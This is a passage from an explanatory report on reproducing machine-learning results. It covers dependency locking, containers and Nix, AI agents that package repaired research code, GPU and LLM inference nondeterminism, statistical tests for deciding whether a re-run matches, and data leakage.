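| Version list | versions of the packages it names | packages that those packages need; Python itself | new releases replace whatever the author didn't pin |
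| Lock file | the exact version of every package | system libraries, driver, hardware | servers withdraw old packages, or the packages need an old Python |
| Container image | all the software files above the operating system's core | driver, hardware | someone deletes the image, or new GPUs need newer libraries |
| Dockerfile | the steps for building an image | whatever versions the steps download | each rebuild may download something newer |
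| Nix recipe | the source code and build tools of every package | driver, hardware | source code disappears from its original site |

None of them can fix a remote service.

A version list, usually a file called `requirements.txt`, is often incomplete. In the study by Pimentel and colleagues, 45% of notebooks from repositories with declared dependencies failed because of a missing package, compared with 31% of notebooks without any declaration. The second figure was lower because those notebooks ran in the large Anaconda bundle, which already contained many of the packages they needed.

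A test machine with many packages already installed can hide gaps in a paper's list of required packages. This could happen with Metacheck, whose standard image for R, a statistics language, includes about 750 packages to save installation time. According to The 20% Statistician, most papers then need few or no extra packages. This makes the analysis easier to check, but a successful run is weaker evidence that the author declared every required package.

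A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including those that other packages depend on. Most lock files also give a hash for each file. The `requirements.txt` in the sample script is a lock file despite its name, but the script still installs whatever versions of `python3-venv` and `curl` Ubuntu currently offers.

#### Images and recipes for images

A container image is a snapshot of a file system that includes the operating system's files, the libraries and the code. Docker is the best-known program for building and running such images. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) point out that a container still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. The GPU driver works through the kernel, so it also comes from the host machine. Images are also large, usually work on only one type of processor,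 and are hard for a reader to inspect.

Many authors publish only the Dockerfile, the recipe for building the image. For the classifier it might be:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim
RUN pip install torch torchvision
COPY . /app
```

Every line except the last can produce a different result on each build. The name `python:3.11-slim` refers to the latest image published under that name, and the second line installs the current versions of both packages, so a build in 2026 contains different software from a build in 2024. The author can prevent this by adding the base image's hash to the first line and installing from a lock file in the second.

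Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tested how reliably Dockerfiles work. He sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories whose Dockerfiles had changed in 2024 and successfully built images from 1,123 of them (56.1%). He built each image twice on the same platform and compared the hashes. The hashes matched for 30 pairs (2.7%), and for another 209 after he set all the timestamps to a fixed date.

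The 2.7% figure understates how well Dockerfiles serve this purpose, because many of the differences were in installation logs and caches, which don't affect a classifier's accuracy. Malka and colleagues distinguish between a new image that is identical bit for bit, one that contains the same software in the same versions, and one that merely builds. The second standard is enough for most experiments. It is more worrying that 44% of the repositories produced no image at all, although people had been working on them in 2024. Some of these failures were timeouts or repositories that had gone offline.

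A stored container image avoids all these problems as long as someone keeps it and has hardware that can run it. Authors who care about long-term reproducibility should archive both the image, which preserves the software that ran, and the Dockerfile, which shows how they built it.

#### Nix and Guix

Nix and Guix are functional package managers, which treat each package as the output of a function whose inputs are its source code, compiler, required libraries and build commands. According to *Lila* (2026), Nix turns these inputs into an exact build recipe with its own hash. If any input changes, so does the hash.

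Nix builds each package in an isolated environment, so a stray library on the author's machine can't affect the build. According to *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), Nix also puts hashes in the packages' file paths, which lets many versions of the same package coexist. Another researcher can therefore install the libraries for a 2021 paper without changing those for a 2026 one.

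The evidence on ageing is better for Nix than for Dockerfiles. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 versions of Nix's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023, and concluded that functional package management does enable reproducible builds at scale. Among the packages that didn't match bit for bit, 15% had the build date written into them, a difference that rarely matters to an experiment.

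Building a package from an old recipe still requires the old source code. Nix can often avoid the build by downloading a finished package from a cache. *Attributing and Referencing (Research) Software* (2019) describes a further safeguard in Guix, which fetches a copy of the source code from the Software Heritage archive if the original site no longer has it.

The main drawback is that an author has to learn an unfamiliar system and write a recipe for any package that isn't in the collection. For a project with ordinary Python packages, a lock file and an archived image take much less work and prevent most of the same failures.

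### One hundred packages from software engineering

Muttakin and colleagues tested by hand how well such preparation works. They sampled 100 artifacts from papers published between 2015 and 2024 at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference whose authors should be better than most at packaging software. They included only artifacts that were online and contained something to run.

Two people, with more than 12 and 15 years of programming experience, spent about 650 hours testing the artifacts. The first tried every artifact, and the second retried those that had failed. The second attempt changed the result for only one of 37 artifacts, so the failures were not due to gaps in one person's knowledge.

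In the end 40 artifacts ran fully, 24 ran in part and 36 didn't run. Only 13 of the 40 worked without any changes. The results were as follows for the 40 that ran:

| Outcome | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Same results as the paper | 14 |
| Different results | 12 |
| Output that nobody could compare with the paper | 12 |
| No output | 2 |

The usual summary, 14 out of 40, counts the artifacts in the third row as failures. Those artifacts came with no explanation of how their output related to the paper, so their results may have been right. Of the 26 artifacts whose output could be compared with the paper, 14 matched.

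Problems with the environment affected 55 of the 60 artifacts that didn't fully run. The three most common omissions were system requirements, dependencies and version numbers. Of the artifacts with none of these omissions, 78.8% ran fully, compared with 8% of those with all three. Authors who include this information may also be more careful in other ways, so adding it to an artifact wouldn't necessarily raise its chances of running by as much.

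Newer artifacts were not consistently more likely to run. In the sample, 8 of 11 artifacts from 2021 ran fully, but only 7 of 22 from 2024 did. None of the four artifacts from 2015 and 2016 ran, even though Muttakin and colleagues successfully used a Docker container to recreate Ubuntu 12.04, an operating system from 2012, for one of them, from 2015.

### ReproBridge: keeping the repairs

Muttakin and colleagues spent nearly ten hours on one artifact whose Python packages had circular dependencies. If the solution to such a problem stays in someone's command history, it becomes hidden state again, and the next person who tries to run the artifact has to rediscover it.

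The agents in *ReproBridge* start from a paper and its released code, get the experiments to run, and save the result as repaired code, a tested setup, scripts that launch each experiment, and a guide that explains each choice.

To test whether this helps, the team gave other agents the same tasks in fresh sessions, with either the original code or the package. The 1,029 tasks came from 36 ICML 2026 papers, and each task was to reproduce one number. An attempt succeeded if its number fell within a range based on five earlier runs supervised by people, and if an auditor found no sign of copying or substitution.

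| Agent | Original code | ReproBridge package |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Average | 76.4% | 92.6% |

The package helped the weaker agents most because they no longer had to work out missing details. Opus 5 could already work out many of these when given the original code.

On a subset of 287 tasks, Sonnet 5 succeeded 73.9% of the time with the original code, 81.2% with the working folder from an earlier attempt (including its scripts and logs but not the result files), and 93.0% with the full package. Passing on a folder in which somebody has already done the work therefore explains only part of the gain. Removing any one part of the package lowered the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, with the repaired code and the setup mattering most.

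The code for the image-recognition paper wouldn't install on an H100, and the repair was typical. The package recorded which library versions worked together and which library the user had to compile from source. In a later session, all six of the paper's tasks ran without changes to its code. In another package, the libraries PyTorch and JAX needed conflicting versions of Nvidia's neural-network routines. The solution was to install a CPU-only version of PyTorch and let only JAX use the GPU.

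The success rates with the original code are higher than an outsider should expect from an average paper, because the team started with 1,463 results and kept only those that people had managed to reproduce. The excluded results included 186 that had failed because of missing files, dependencies or faulty code, where help would be most useful. All the GPU runs used H100s, so the test provides little evidence of how well the packages will run on other hardware or in five years.

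Each package cost about $140 in model fees. Later attempts were cheaper, but the savings would cover that cost only after all the papers had been repeated 8 to 13 times with three of the agents, or about 76 times with the inexpensive Gemini model. The higher success rate is a better reason to make a package than the savings are.

A package can also pass on a mistake. In the first round of tests, 813 failures turned into successes, but 136 successes turned into failures. Where a paper and its code disagree, ReproBridge follows the paper and notes the conflict in the guide. For one paper, it found a learning rate of 0.0001 in the text and 0.001 in the code. If the code produced the reported results, the package would preserve the wrong learning rate. The team therefore recommends that authors run the tool before they submit, when they can still check which rate they used.

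## Nondeterminism and deciding whether two results match

Even with the right learning rate, the same libraries and the same type of GPU, a stranger who retrains the image classifier may get 78.9% instead of 79.4%. Part of the difference comes from randomness the authors deliberately built into training, and part from how computers round numbers. She then has to decide whether 78.9% counts as the same result.

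### Randomness that seeds control

Training a neural network uses random numbers in several places. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists the starting weights, the order of the training examples, random changes to the data (such as cropping or flipping an image), and layers that randomly set some values to zero. Language models also use random numbers when they sample text.

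These numbers come from a generator that computes a sequence from a starting value, the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence, so the sample script passes `--seed 0` to `train.py`.

However, one program can contain several generators, since Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own. PyTorch's user guide *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that some libraries create extra NumPy generators that the usual seeding command doesn't reach. If `train.py` seeds only PyTorch, every run might start from the same weights but crop the images differently. The guide also doesn't guarantee the same results from the same seed on another PyTorch release or platform.

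### Variation that remains with the seed fixed

Pham and colleagues trained an image classifier 16 times on the same data, GPU model and library versions, with every seed fixed. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%.

The main cause is that the order of an addition can change its result. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so near 100 million it can represent only multiples of 8. In 32-bit arithmetic,

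(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 100,000,001 isn't available, so the computer rounds it to 100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

Neural networks add up long lists of numbers, and a GPU divides each list among many cores, which each compute a partial sum. If the program adds each partial sum to the total as soon as it arrives, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, and that can change from run to run. Many operations avoid this by combining the partial sums in a fixed order. PyTorch's faster routines for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different positions in its input, do this when computing the model's output. But by default, they don't guarantee the same result when computing how to change the weights.

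The order can also change because the software selects a different algorithm. Nvidia's neural-network library can time several algorithms the first time a program calls an operation, then keep the fastest. If two are about equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing can change which one it keeps. Parallel data loading is another cause, because the loading processes can finish in a different order and change the order of the training examples, even with the same shuffling seed.

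Shorter number formats make the rounding coarser. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format, FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. The next BF16 number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives a total of 1, because each small number is rounded away when it is added separately. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

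These differences grow because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Two runs that differ in the last digit of one weight make almost the same adjustments at first. Then some value falls just above a threshold in one run and just below it in the other, and the next adjustments differ more. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, describe how Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows and found that even this could lead to substantially different performance.

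This also explains why fixing the seed alone may achieve little. Either a new seed or a rounding difference is enough to make two runs diverge, so removing one leaves most of the spread in scores. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) compares 50 training runs that shared a seed with runs that used different seeds, and attributes 74% to 87% of the standard deviation in scores to GPU calculations. It concludes that these matter much more than the other sources of randomness, but a better explanation is that the effects of the sources aren't additive.

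### Making a training run repeatable

For the classifier, these lines at the start of `train.py` would control most of the sources:

```python
import os, random
os.environ["CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG"] = ":4096:8"
import numpy, torch

random.seed(0)
numpy.random.seed(0)
torch.manual_seed(0)
torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False      # don't pick algorithms by timing
torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)    # stop if no repeatable version exists
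```

The first setting makes Nvidia's matrix routines repeatable. If the program loads data in several processes, each of them needs a seed too. The run will often be slower.

Some authors add the option `warn_only=True` to the last line so that the program doesn't stop. According to PyTorch, the fast attention routines then print one warning and run their nondeterministic versions. A reader who finds the line in the code should therefore check the log for that warning.

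Coakley and Gundersen tested their settings by training for one epoch with the same seed on each machine in their cluster and checking that the accuracies agreed. An author can do the same in a few minutes, and if two runs differ after one epoch, they won't be identical after 90. Comparing hashes of the weights would make the test stricter.

Larger systems need more settings to make runs repeatable. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) reports considerable variation between runs of a Go-playing program with the same seed, and notes that machines in large training jobs may send their updates in a different order each time. But even a complicated job can be fully repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two runs of reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates answers and learns from their scores. The runs produced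 identical curves, which required deterministic settings in the training software, the communication between GPUs and the program that generated the answers.

### Language models at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each one. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and no random numbers are involved, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs.

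In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight that gave it as "New York City".

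The operations a language model uses to generate text normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that nondeterminism in text generation comes from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

A user's answer can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, although no text passes between them. A server processes requests in groups, called batches, because a GPU can handle many at once. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one request alone, but with a small batch this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding.

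Such a tiny difference can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once one token differs, all the later ones can too.

#### Twelve set-ups, three number formats

To measure the effect on benchmark scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 set-ups, one for each combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these set-ups, in percentage points, for BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with 10 binary digits after the leading 1) and FP32.

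| Model | Problems | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The DeepSeek model writes long chains of reasoning, which give it more chances to reach a near-tie. In BF16, more than 90% of its MATH500 answers diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer moves the score by 3.3 points, which partly explains the 9.15 figure.

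Averaging scores over several randomly sampled answers to each problem reduces the effect, but the evidence from these averages is less clear. With 64 answers per problem on AIME'24, the DeepSeek model's average score varied more between set-ups in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), though sampling noise probably accounts for much of both figures.

Changing only the load on a model can change much of its text while barely affecting its score. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K test, first eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Someone comparing transcripts would have found that 60% of them failed to reproduce, even though the scores almost matched.

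### Deterministic modes and their cost

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, now offer modes meant to make each answer independent of the rest of the batch. They keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. With routines of this kind, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were all identical.

Deterministic modes are slower. A job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version from Thinking Machines Lab, and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang's mode in September 2025. On larger models spread over four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. The highest multiples came from overloaded servers with growing queues, so a script that sends a fixed set of questions at a moderate rate should slow down less.

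Companies that serve many users have more reason to worry about the cost. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing a repeatable answer could slow the whole batch, reducing throughput by 56%. Several newer systems are much cheaper:

- Detent keeps the fast routines but stops the batch from influencing which one the software selects. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token.
- *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch and adds 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's normal time, whereas vLLM's own mode more than doubles it.
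- *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference, the approach behind the built-in modes.

Even a doubled running time is usually acceptable for a reproduction script, because the evaluation runs once. Checking that the mode works for the model in question is more important. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared models' raw next-token scores bit by bit under different batches and other server conditions. With vLLM's mode, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B matched every time, but those for Gemma 3 4B matched in only 193 or 242 of 296 batch comparisons, depending on the attention routine. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta version and lists Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3, among the tested models.

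SGLang's mode also had mismatches on Gemma 3. With one of its attention routines, results matched in all the batch comparisons on Llama but in only 3 of the 384 comparisons that tested whether the model processes a token the same way in a prompt as when it has just generated that token. Qin and colleagues don't consider every mismatch a bug, since the modes may be good enough for their intended uses. An author who needs identical output should test the exact combination of model and software.

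These modes also don't promise the same output on different hardware. FP32 is more useful if the checker has another type of GPU, since Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups included two types. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues cut memory use by 34% relative to full FP32 by storing the weights in BF16 and converting each one to FP32 just before use. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a correction for differences between number formats that adds less than 4% to running time on one GPU type, but it doesn't guarantee identical text.

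These measures help with a commercial model behind a remote interface only if its provider offers such a mode. If it doesn't, the authors can at least report how much the score changes when they repeat the whole evaluation.

### How far apart training runs land

In 2020, few authors knew how much their own results varied. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know or were unsure that results can vary even when the random seeds are fixed. Of 225 papers that trained and evaluated deep-learning systems, only 19.5% used repeated runs to measure variation.

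With default settings, the accuracy of one small network ranged from 87.8% to 98.6% across 16 runs. For another network, four of 16 runs had accuracies below 20%, while the best reached 99.0%. One paper claimed an improvement of 0.8 points on an architecture whose accuracy had varied by 2.9 points with every seed fixed.

Differences of this size can reverse a ranking. Coakley and Gundersen report that Reimers and Gurevych re-ran two systems for finding names in text, whose published scores were 90.94% and 91.21%. The system with the lower published score did better over many seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues, in *Unreproducible Research Is Reproducible*, also found that changing the seed often changed which image classifier appeared best.

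The newest measurements are much larger. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, a total of 18,600 training runs, using deterministic settings so that only the seed varied. A few of their image classifiers show how different the spread can be:

| Model | Images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 0.17 points | 1.03 points |
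| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 0.61 | 3.19 |
| ResNet110 | CIFAR-100 | 70.77% | 0.49 | 2.83 |
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| ResNet101 | Oxford Flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 | 9.02 |

The standard deviations in the table differ by a factor of ten, and neither a model's size nor its average accuracy reliably predicts its standard deviation. A checker therefore can't safely guess the variation from a similar paper. The models in the table are image classifiers, and the others in the study forecast time series, so the figures are weak evidence about the training of language models.

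The gap between the best and worst run also grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed results, it averages about 3.5 standard deviations in 16 runs and about 5 in 100. The 2.9-point gap that Pham and colleagues found in 16 runs therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points.

The spread can be much larger early in training. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst of 100 seeds was 11.0 points after 10 epochs, 4.8 after 20, and 1.2 after 200. A checker who stops the classifier at epoch 15 and compares her accuracy with the log should allow for the larger spread, unless her run is supposed to match the authors' run exactly.

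### Four rules for calling a match

Suppose the authors trained the classifier five times, with an average accuracy of 79.4% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. (These figures are invented.) Whether a new result matches depends on the rule:

| Rule | What counts as a match | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the same number of correct images for the same seed | rejects honest runs with different rounding |
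| Fixed percentage, here 5% | 75.4% to 83.4% | ignores how much the result normally varies |
| Statistical interval, here 95% | 78.2% to 80.6% for one new run | needs a good estimate of the variation |
| Direction of an effect | the new method beats the old one again | luck alone passes half the time |

Requiring an exact match makes sense for steps that should have no randomness, such as counting the images in a dataset or recomputing a table from saved predictions. In these steps, even a small difference indicates that the data or code changed. For a training run, requiring an exact match makes sense only if the seed, software and hardware are the same and the settings are deterministic.

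A fixed percentage tolerance is easy to apply to many papers at once, but the result can depend on an arbitrary choice between accuracy and error rate. An accuracy of 79.4% is an error rate of 20.6%. Five percent of the accuracy is 4.0 points, and 5% of the error rate is 1.0 point, so a new run with 77.4% accuracy would match under the first version and fail under the second. The rule can also be far too loose or too strict. For the ResNet110 that averaged 93.56% accuracy, 5% is 4.7 points, or more than 27 standard deviations. For a small model that sometimes fails to train at all, a 5% tolerance might reject many faithful runs.

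Ordinary variation may explain some of the 76 out-of-tolerance results that Salunkhe and colleagues recorded, and some of the conflicting reproductions of ICML 2026 papers.

The direction of an effect is often closer to what a paper claims than an exact number is. For example, one result-match item in PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues give as an illustration, requires only that removing a component lower the average score in every set-up tested.

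But if the new method is no better than the old one, a single comparison will still favor it about half the time, so one agreement has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. If the method has to win six independent comparisons, it will do so by chance only once in 64 times. This rule also accepts an effect that has shrunk almost to nothing, as in the LayerNorm Scaling example.

A real effect can also fail the test. If the old method averages 78.6%, with the same standard deviation of 0.4, single runs of the two methods will come out in the wrong order about 8% of the time.

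### The interval worked through

A statistical interval bases the tolerance on the variation that the authors measured. Let x be their average over n runs, s their standard deviation, and y the checker's average over m runs. The results are compatible if

|y − x| ≤ t · s · √(1/n + 1/m)

The square root accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For a 95% interval and five runs, t is 2.776.

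With x = 79.4, s = 0.4, n = 5 and m = 1, the margin is

2.776 × 0.4 × √(1/5 + 1/1) = 1.22

or about 1.2 points. A new run with 78.4% is 1.0 point away and is compatible. A run with 78.0% is 1.4 points away and isn't. The stranger's 78.9% is well inside.

More runs on either side narrow the margin. With s still at 0.4, it is, in percentage points:

| Authors' runs | 1 new run | 3 new runs | 5 new runs |
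|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A compatible result may still be weak evidence. Suppose the method really averages 78.4%, a full point below the reported figure, with the same standard deviation. Taking the reported numbers as given, one new run would still fall within the margin about 71% of the time. It would do so 95% of the time if the claim were true, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. With five new runs, the average would fall within the narrower margin only about 5% of the time if the method really averages 78.4%, and the ratio rises to about 20. A checker who is able to do several runs should therefore do so, even if the first result is compatible.

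With 95% intervals, one faithful comparison in 20 will fail by chance. In a table with 40 independent results, about two should fall outside their intervals even if nothing is wrong. A single miss is a reason to rerun the experiment before accusing anyone of an error.

#### What the interval assumes

The formula assumes that the results of repeated runs are normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen found significant departures from normality in 71 of 122 cases. For image classifiers, 12 of 28 cases departed from normality, mostly by a little, so the interval is a reasonable approximation for them. For time-series models, 59 of 94 did, 37 of them substantially, and unusually bad runs were nearly three times as common as for image classifiers.

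If the authors publish the result of every run, a checker can avoid this assumption by ranking her new run among theirs. When nothing has changed, the new run is equally likely to land at any rank. With 19 published runs, it will be the worst of the 20 only 5% of the time. With five, it will be the worst about 17% of the time, so this method needs more runs than most papers report.

The formula also assumes that the checker's runs vary as much as the authors' runs, and for the same reasons. If the authors changed only the seed, their standard deviation doesn't cover a different split of the data or new test images. With 5,000 new images, the choice of images alone would add a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, more than the 0.4 from training. If the authors repeated one seed with deterministic settings, their standard deviation is zero and the formula would reject almost any other run.

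Finally, x must be the average of all the runs. If the authors chose the best seeds to report, it will be too high.

Papers often write "79.4 ± 0.4" without explaining the second number. It might be the standard deviation of the runs or the standard error of their average, which is the standard deviation divided by √n. With five runs, the margin for one new run is 1.2 points if 0.4 is the standard deviation. If 0.4 is the standard error, the standard deviation is about 0.9 and the margin is 2.7 points. A reader could tell which it is from the individual results in the log.

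### When the paper reports one run

A single reported number doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so the checker has to measure that herself. She can use the same formula with n = 1, taking s from her own m runs and t for m − 1 degrees of freedom. If her five runs average 78.9% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the margin is again 1.2 points, so the reported 79.4% is compatible with her results.

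This takes about 26 hours of training for the classifier. A mistake in her set-up could also make her runs erratic, which would raise the standard deviation and make almost any published number appear compatible. She should look at the individual runs before trusting the margin.

If the checker can do only one run, neither side has an estimate of the variation. Using an estimate from other image classifiers doesn't help much, because the standard deviations of the five in the table of measured spreads range from 0.17 to 1.78 points, which would put the margin for comparing two single runs anywhere from 0.5 to 4.9 points. A difference of 0.3 points would be unremarkable and one of 8 points would need an explanation, but she should record most differences in between as inconclusive.

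She could also try to repeat the authors' run exactly, with the same seed, software and type of GPU. If the settings are deterministic, she doesn't need an estimate of the variation for this test.

### Identical results and agreement across seeds

For some questions, an exact match is the strongest possible outcome. Suppose the authors' log records 3,970 correct images out of 5,000, and a checker gets 3,970 with the same seed. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.4 points, or 20 images, another seed would give exactly that count only about 2% of the time. Unless the script copied the number, the checker has good evidence that she repeated the authors' run. A match on all 5,000 predictions or on the hash of the trained weights would be much stronger evidence.

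But the match is almost no evidence of how the method performs with other seeds. If seed 0 gives 79.4%, a deterministic script will print 79.4% every time, whether the method averages 78.4% or 79.4% across seeds. The likelihood ratio for the claim about the average is therefore 1, as it was for data leakage.

Five runs with new seeds that score between 78.9% and 79.8% are better evidence for that claim, although none reproduces the original number exactly. They show that the accuracy doesn't depend on one lucky set of starting weights. If the runs also use another type of GPU, they show that it doesn't depend on one particular order of addition.

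A repeatable output can be incorrect. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce outputs that differ from those the model should give.

Starting with the authors' seed makes sense because a mismatch under identical conditions can reveal a missing file or a changed library before the checker has used much computing time. She can then use the remaining time to run new seeds. If the first run returns exactly the reported 79.4% and the next five average 78.2%, the authors did get that number, but it overstates how well their method usually works.

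## Errors that a successful re-run does not reveal

A re-run repeats the authors' mistakes along with their results. Running the code with new seeds can show that a reported accuracy was lucky, but if some of the test images were also in the training set, accuracy will be inflated with every seed. A re-run also doesn't reveal a poorly chosen metric or an unfair comparison with another method. To find such errors, someone has to read the code, examine a complete record of the runs, or test the claim with new data or new code.

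### A leak that survives every re-run

Suppose researchers want to predict which patients will respond to a drug. They have measured 5,000 genes in 100 patients, half of whom responded. None of the genes is related to the response, so no model's true accuracy can exceed 50%.

The researchers first pick the ten genes that correlate most strongly with the response. Then they set aside 20 patients for testing and train a model on the other 80:

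```python
genes = top_correlated(X, y, k=10)        # looks at all 100 patients
train, test = split(patients, seed=0)     # 80 for training, 20 for testing
model = fit(X[train][:, genes], y[train])
print(accuracy(model, X[test][:, genes], y[test]))
```

The model never trains on the test patients, but their responses helped to choose the genes. With 100 patients, an irrelevant gene typically has a chance correlation of about 0.1 with the response. The ten strongest of 5,000 such genes average about 0.33, ignoring the sign. These correlations also hold among the test patients, because the researchers included them when choosing. If the genes are independent and the model weights them equally, its expected accuracy is about

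Φ(√10 × 0.33 / √(1 − 0.33²)) = Φ(1.1) ≈ 0.86

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. On 20 test patients, the script might print 0.85, or 17 correct.

Anyone who runs the script on a clean machine will also get 0.85. A different seed selects different test patients, but the researchers also used those patients to choose the genes, so the results still average about 86%. The commands, data and hashes in the log are all genuine.

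A reader of the code could notice that the first two lines are in the wrong order, because the script chooses genes before it splits the patients. If it splits the patients first and chooses genes from only the 80 training patients, the accuracy falls to about 50%. Testing the model on new patients would also give an accuracy of about 50%.

Someone who can run the script but finds the code hard to follow can also check for leaks by shuffling the responses among the patients and running everything again. Nobody can predict shuffled responses, so an accuracy near 86% means that information is leaking. This test misses some other leaks. For example, if the same patient appears twice, once in each set, the shuffle usually gives the two copies unrelated responses, which hides the leak.

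*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) gives an example of a leaky run that appeared successful. The data were simulated measurements of 40 people, mostly noise, and a sound analysis had an AUC of 0.54. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Adding a feature calculated from the outcome raised the AUC to 0.92, but the software's summary of that run still listed five successful rounds of testing and no failures.

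### How common leakage is, and how much it matters

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's machine-learning papers. Every review reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, has grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In one review of legal prediction, 156 of 171 papers had such errors.

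Kapoor and Narayanan sort eight types of leakage into three groups. In the first, the test data aren't properly separated from the training data, as in the gene example. In the second, the model uses a feature that gives the answer away, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the third, the test cases don't represent the cases that the claim is about, for example when a model meant for new patients is tested on other images of its training patients.

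The totals don't give a rate for machine learning as a whole, because they cover only fields where somebody looked, and most of those are medical. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suspect that about 650 papers is a vast underestimate. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), van de Mortel and van Wingen found in 2025 that 45% of the brain-imaging studies in a meta-analysis had used procedures consistent with leakage, also suggesting an undercount. This doesn't prove that all of those studies had leakage or that it changed their conclusions.

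How much a leak matters depends on its type. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran sound and leaky versions of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets in table form, and measured how much each leak raised the AUC:

| Mistake | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or encoding the data before splitting it | at most 0.005 |
| Stopping training when the test score is best | 0.008 |
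| Choosing features before splitting, with many features per row | 0.018 |
| Splitting time-ordered data at random, where the data really change over time | 0.023 |
| Choosing among models by their test scores | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | 0.045 |

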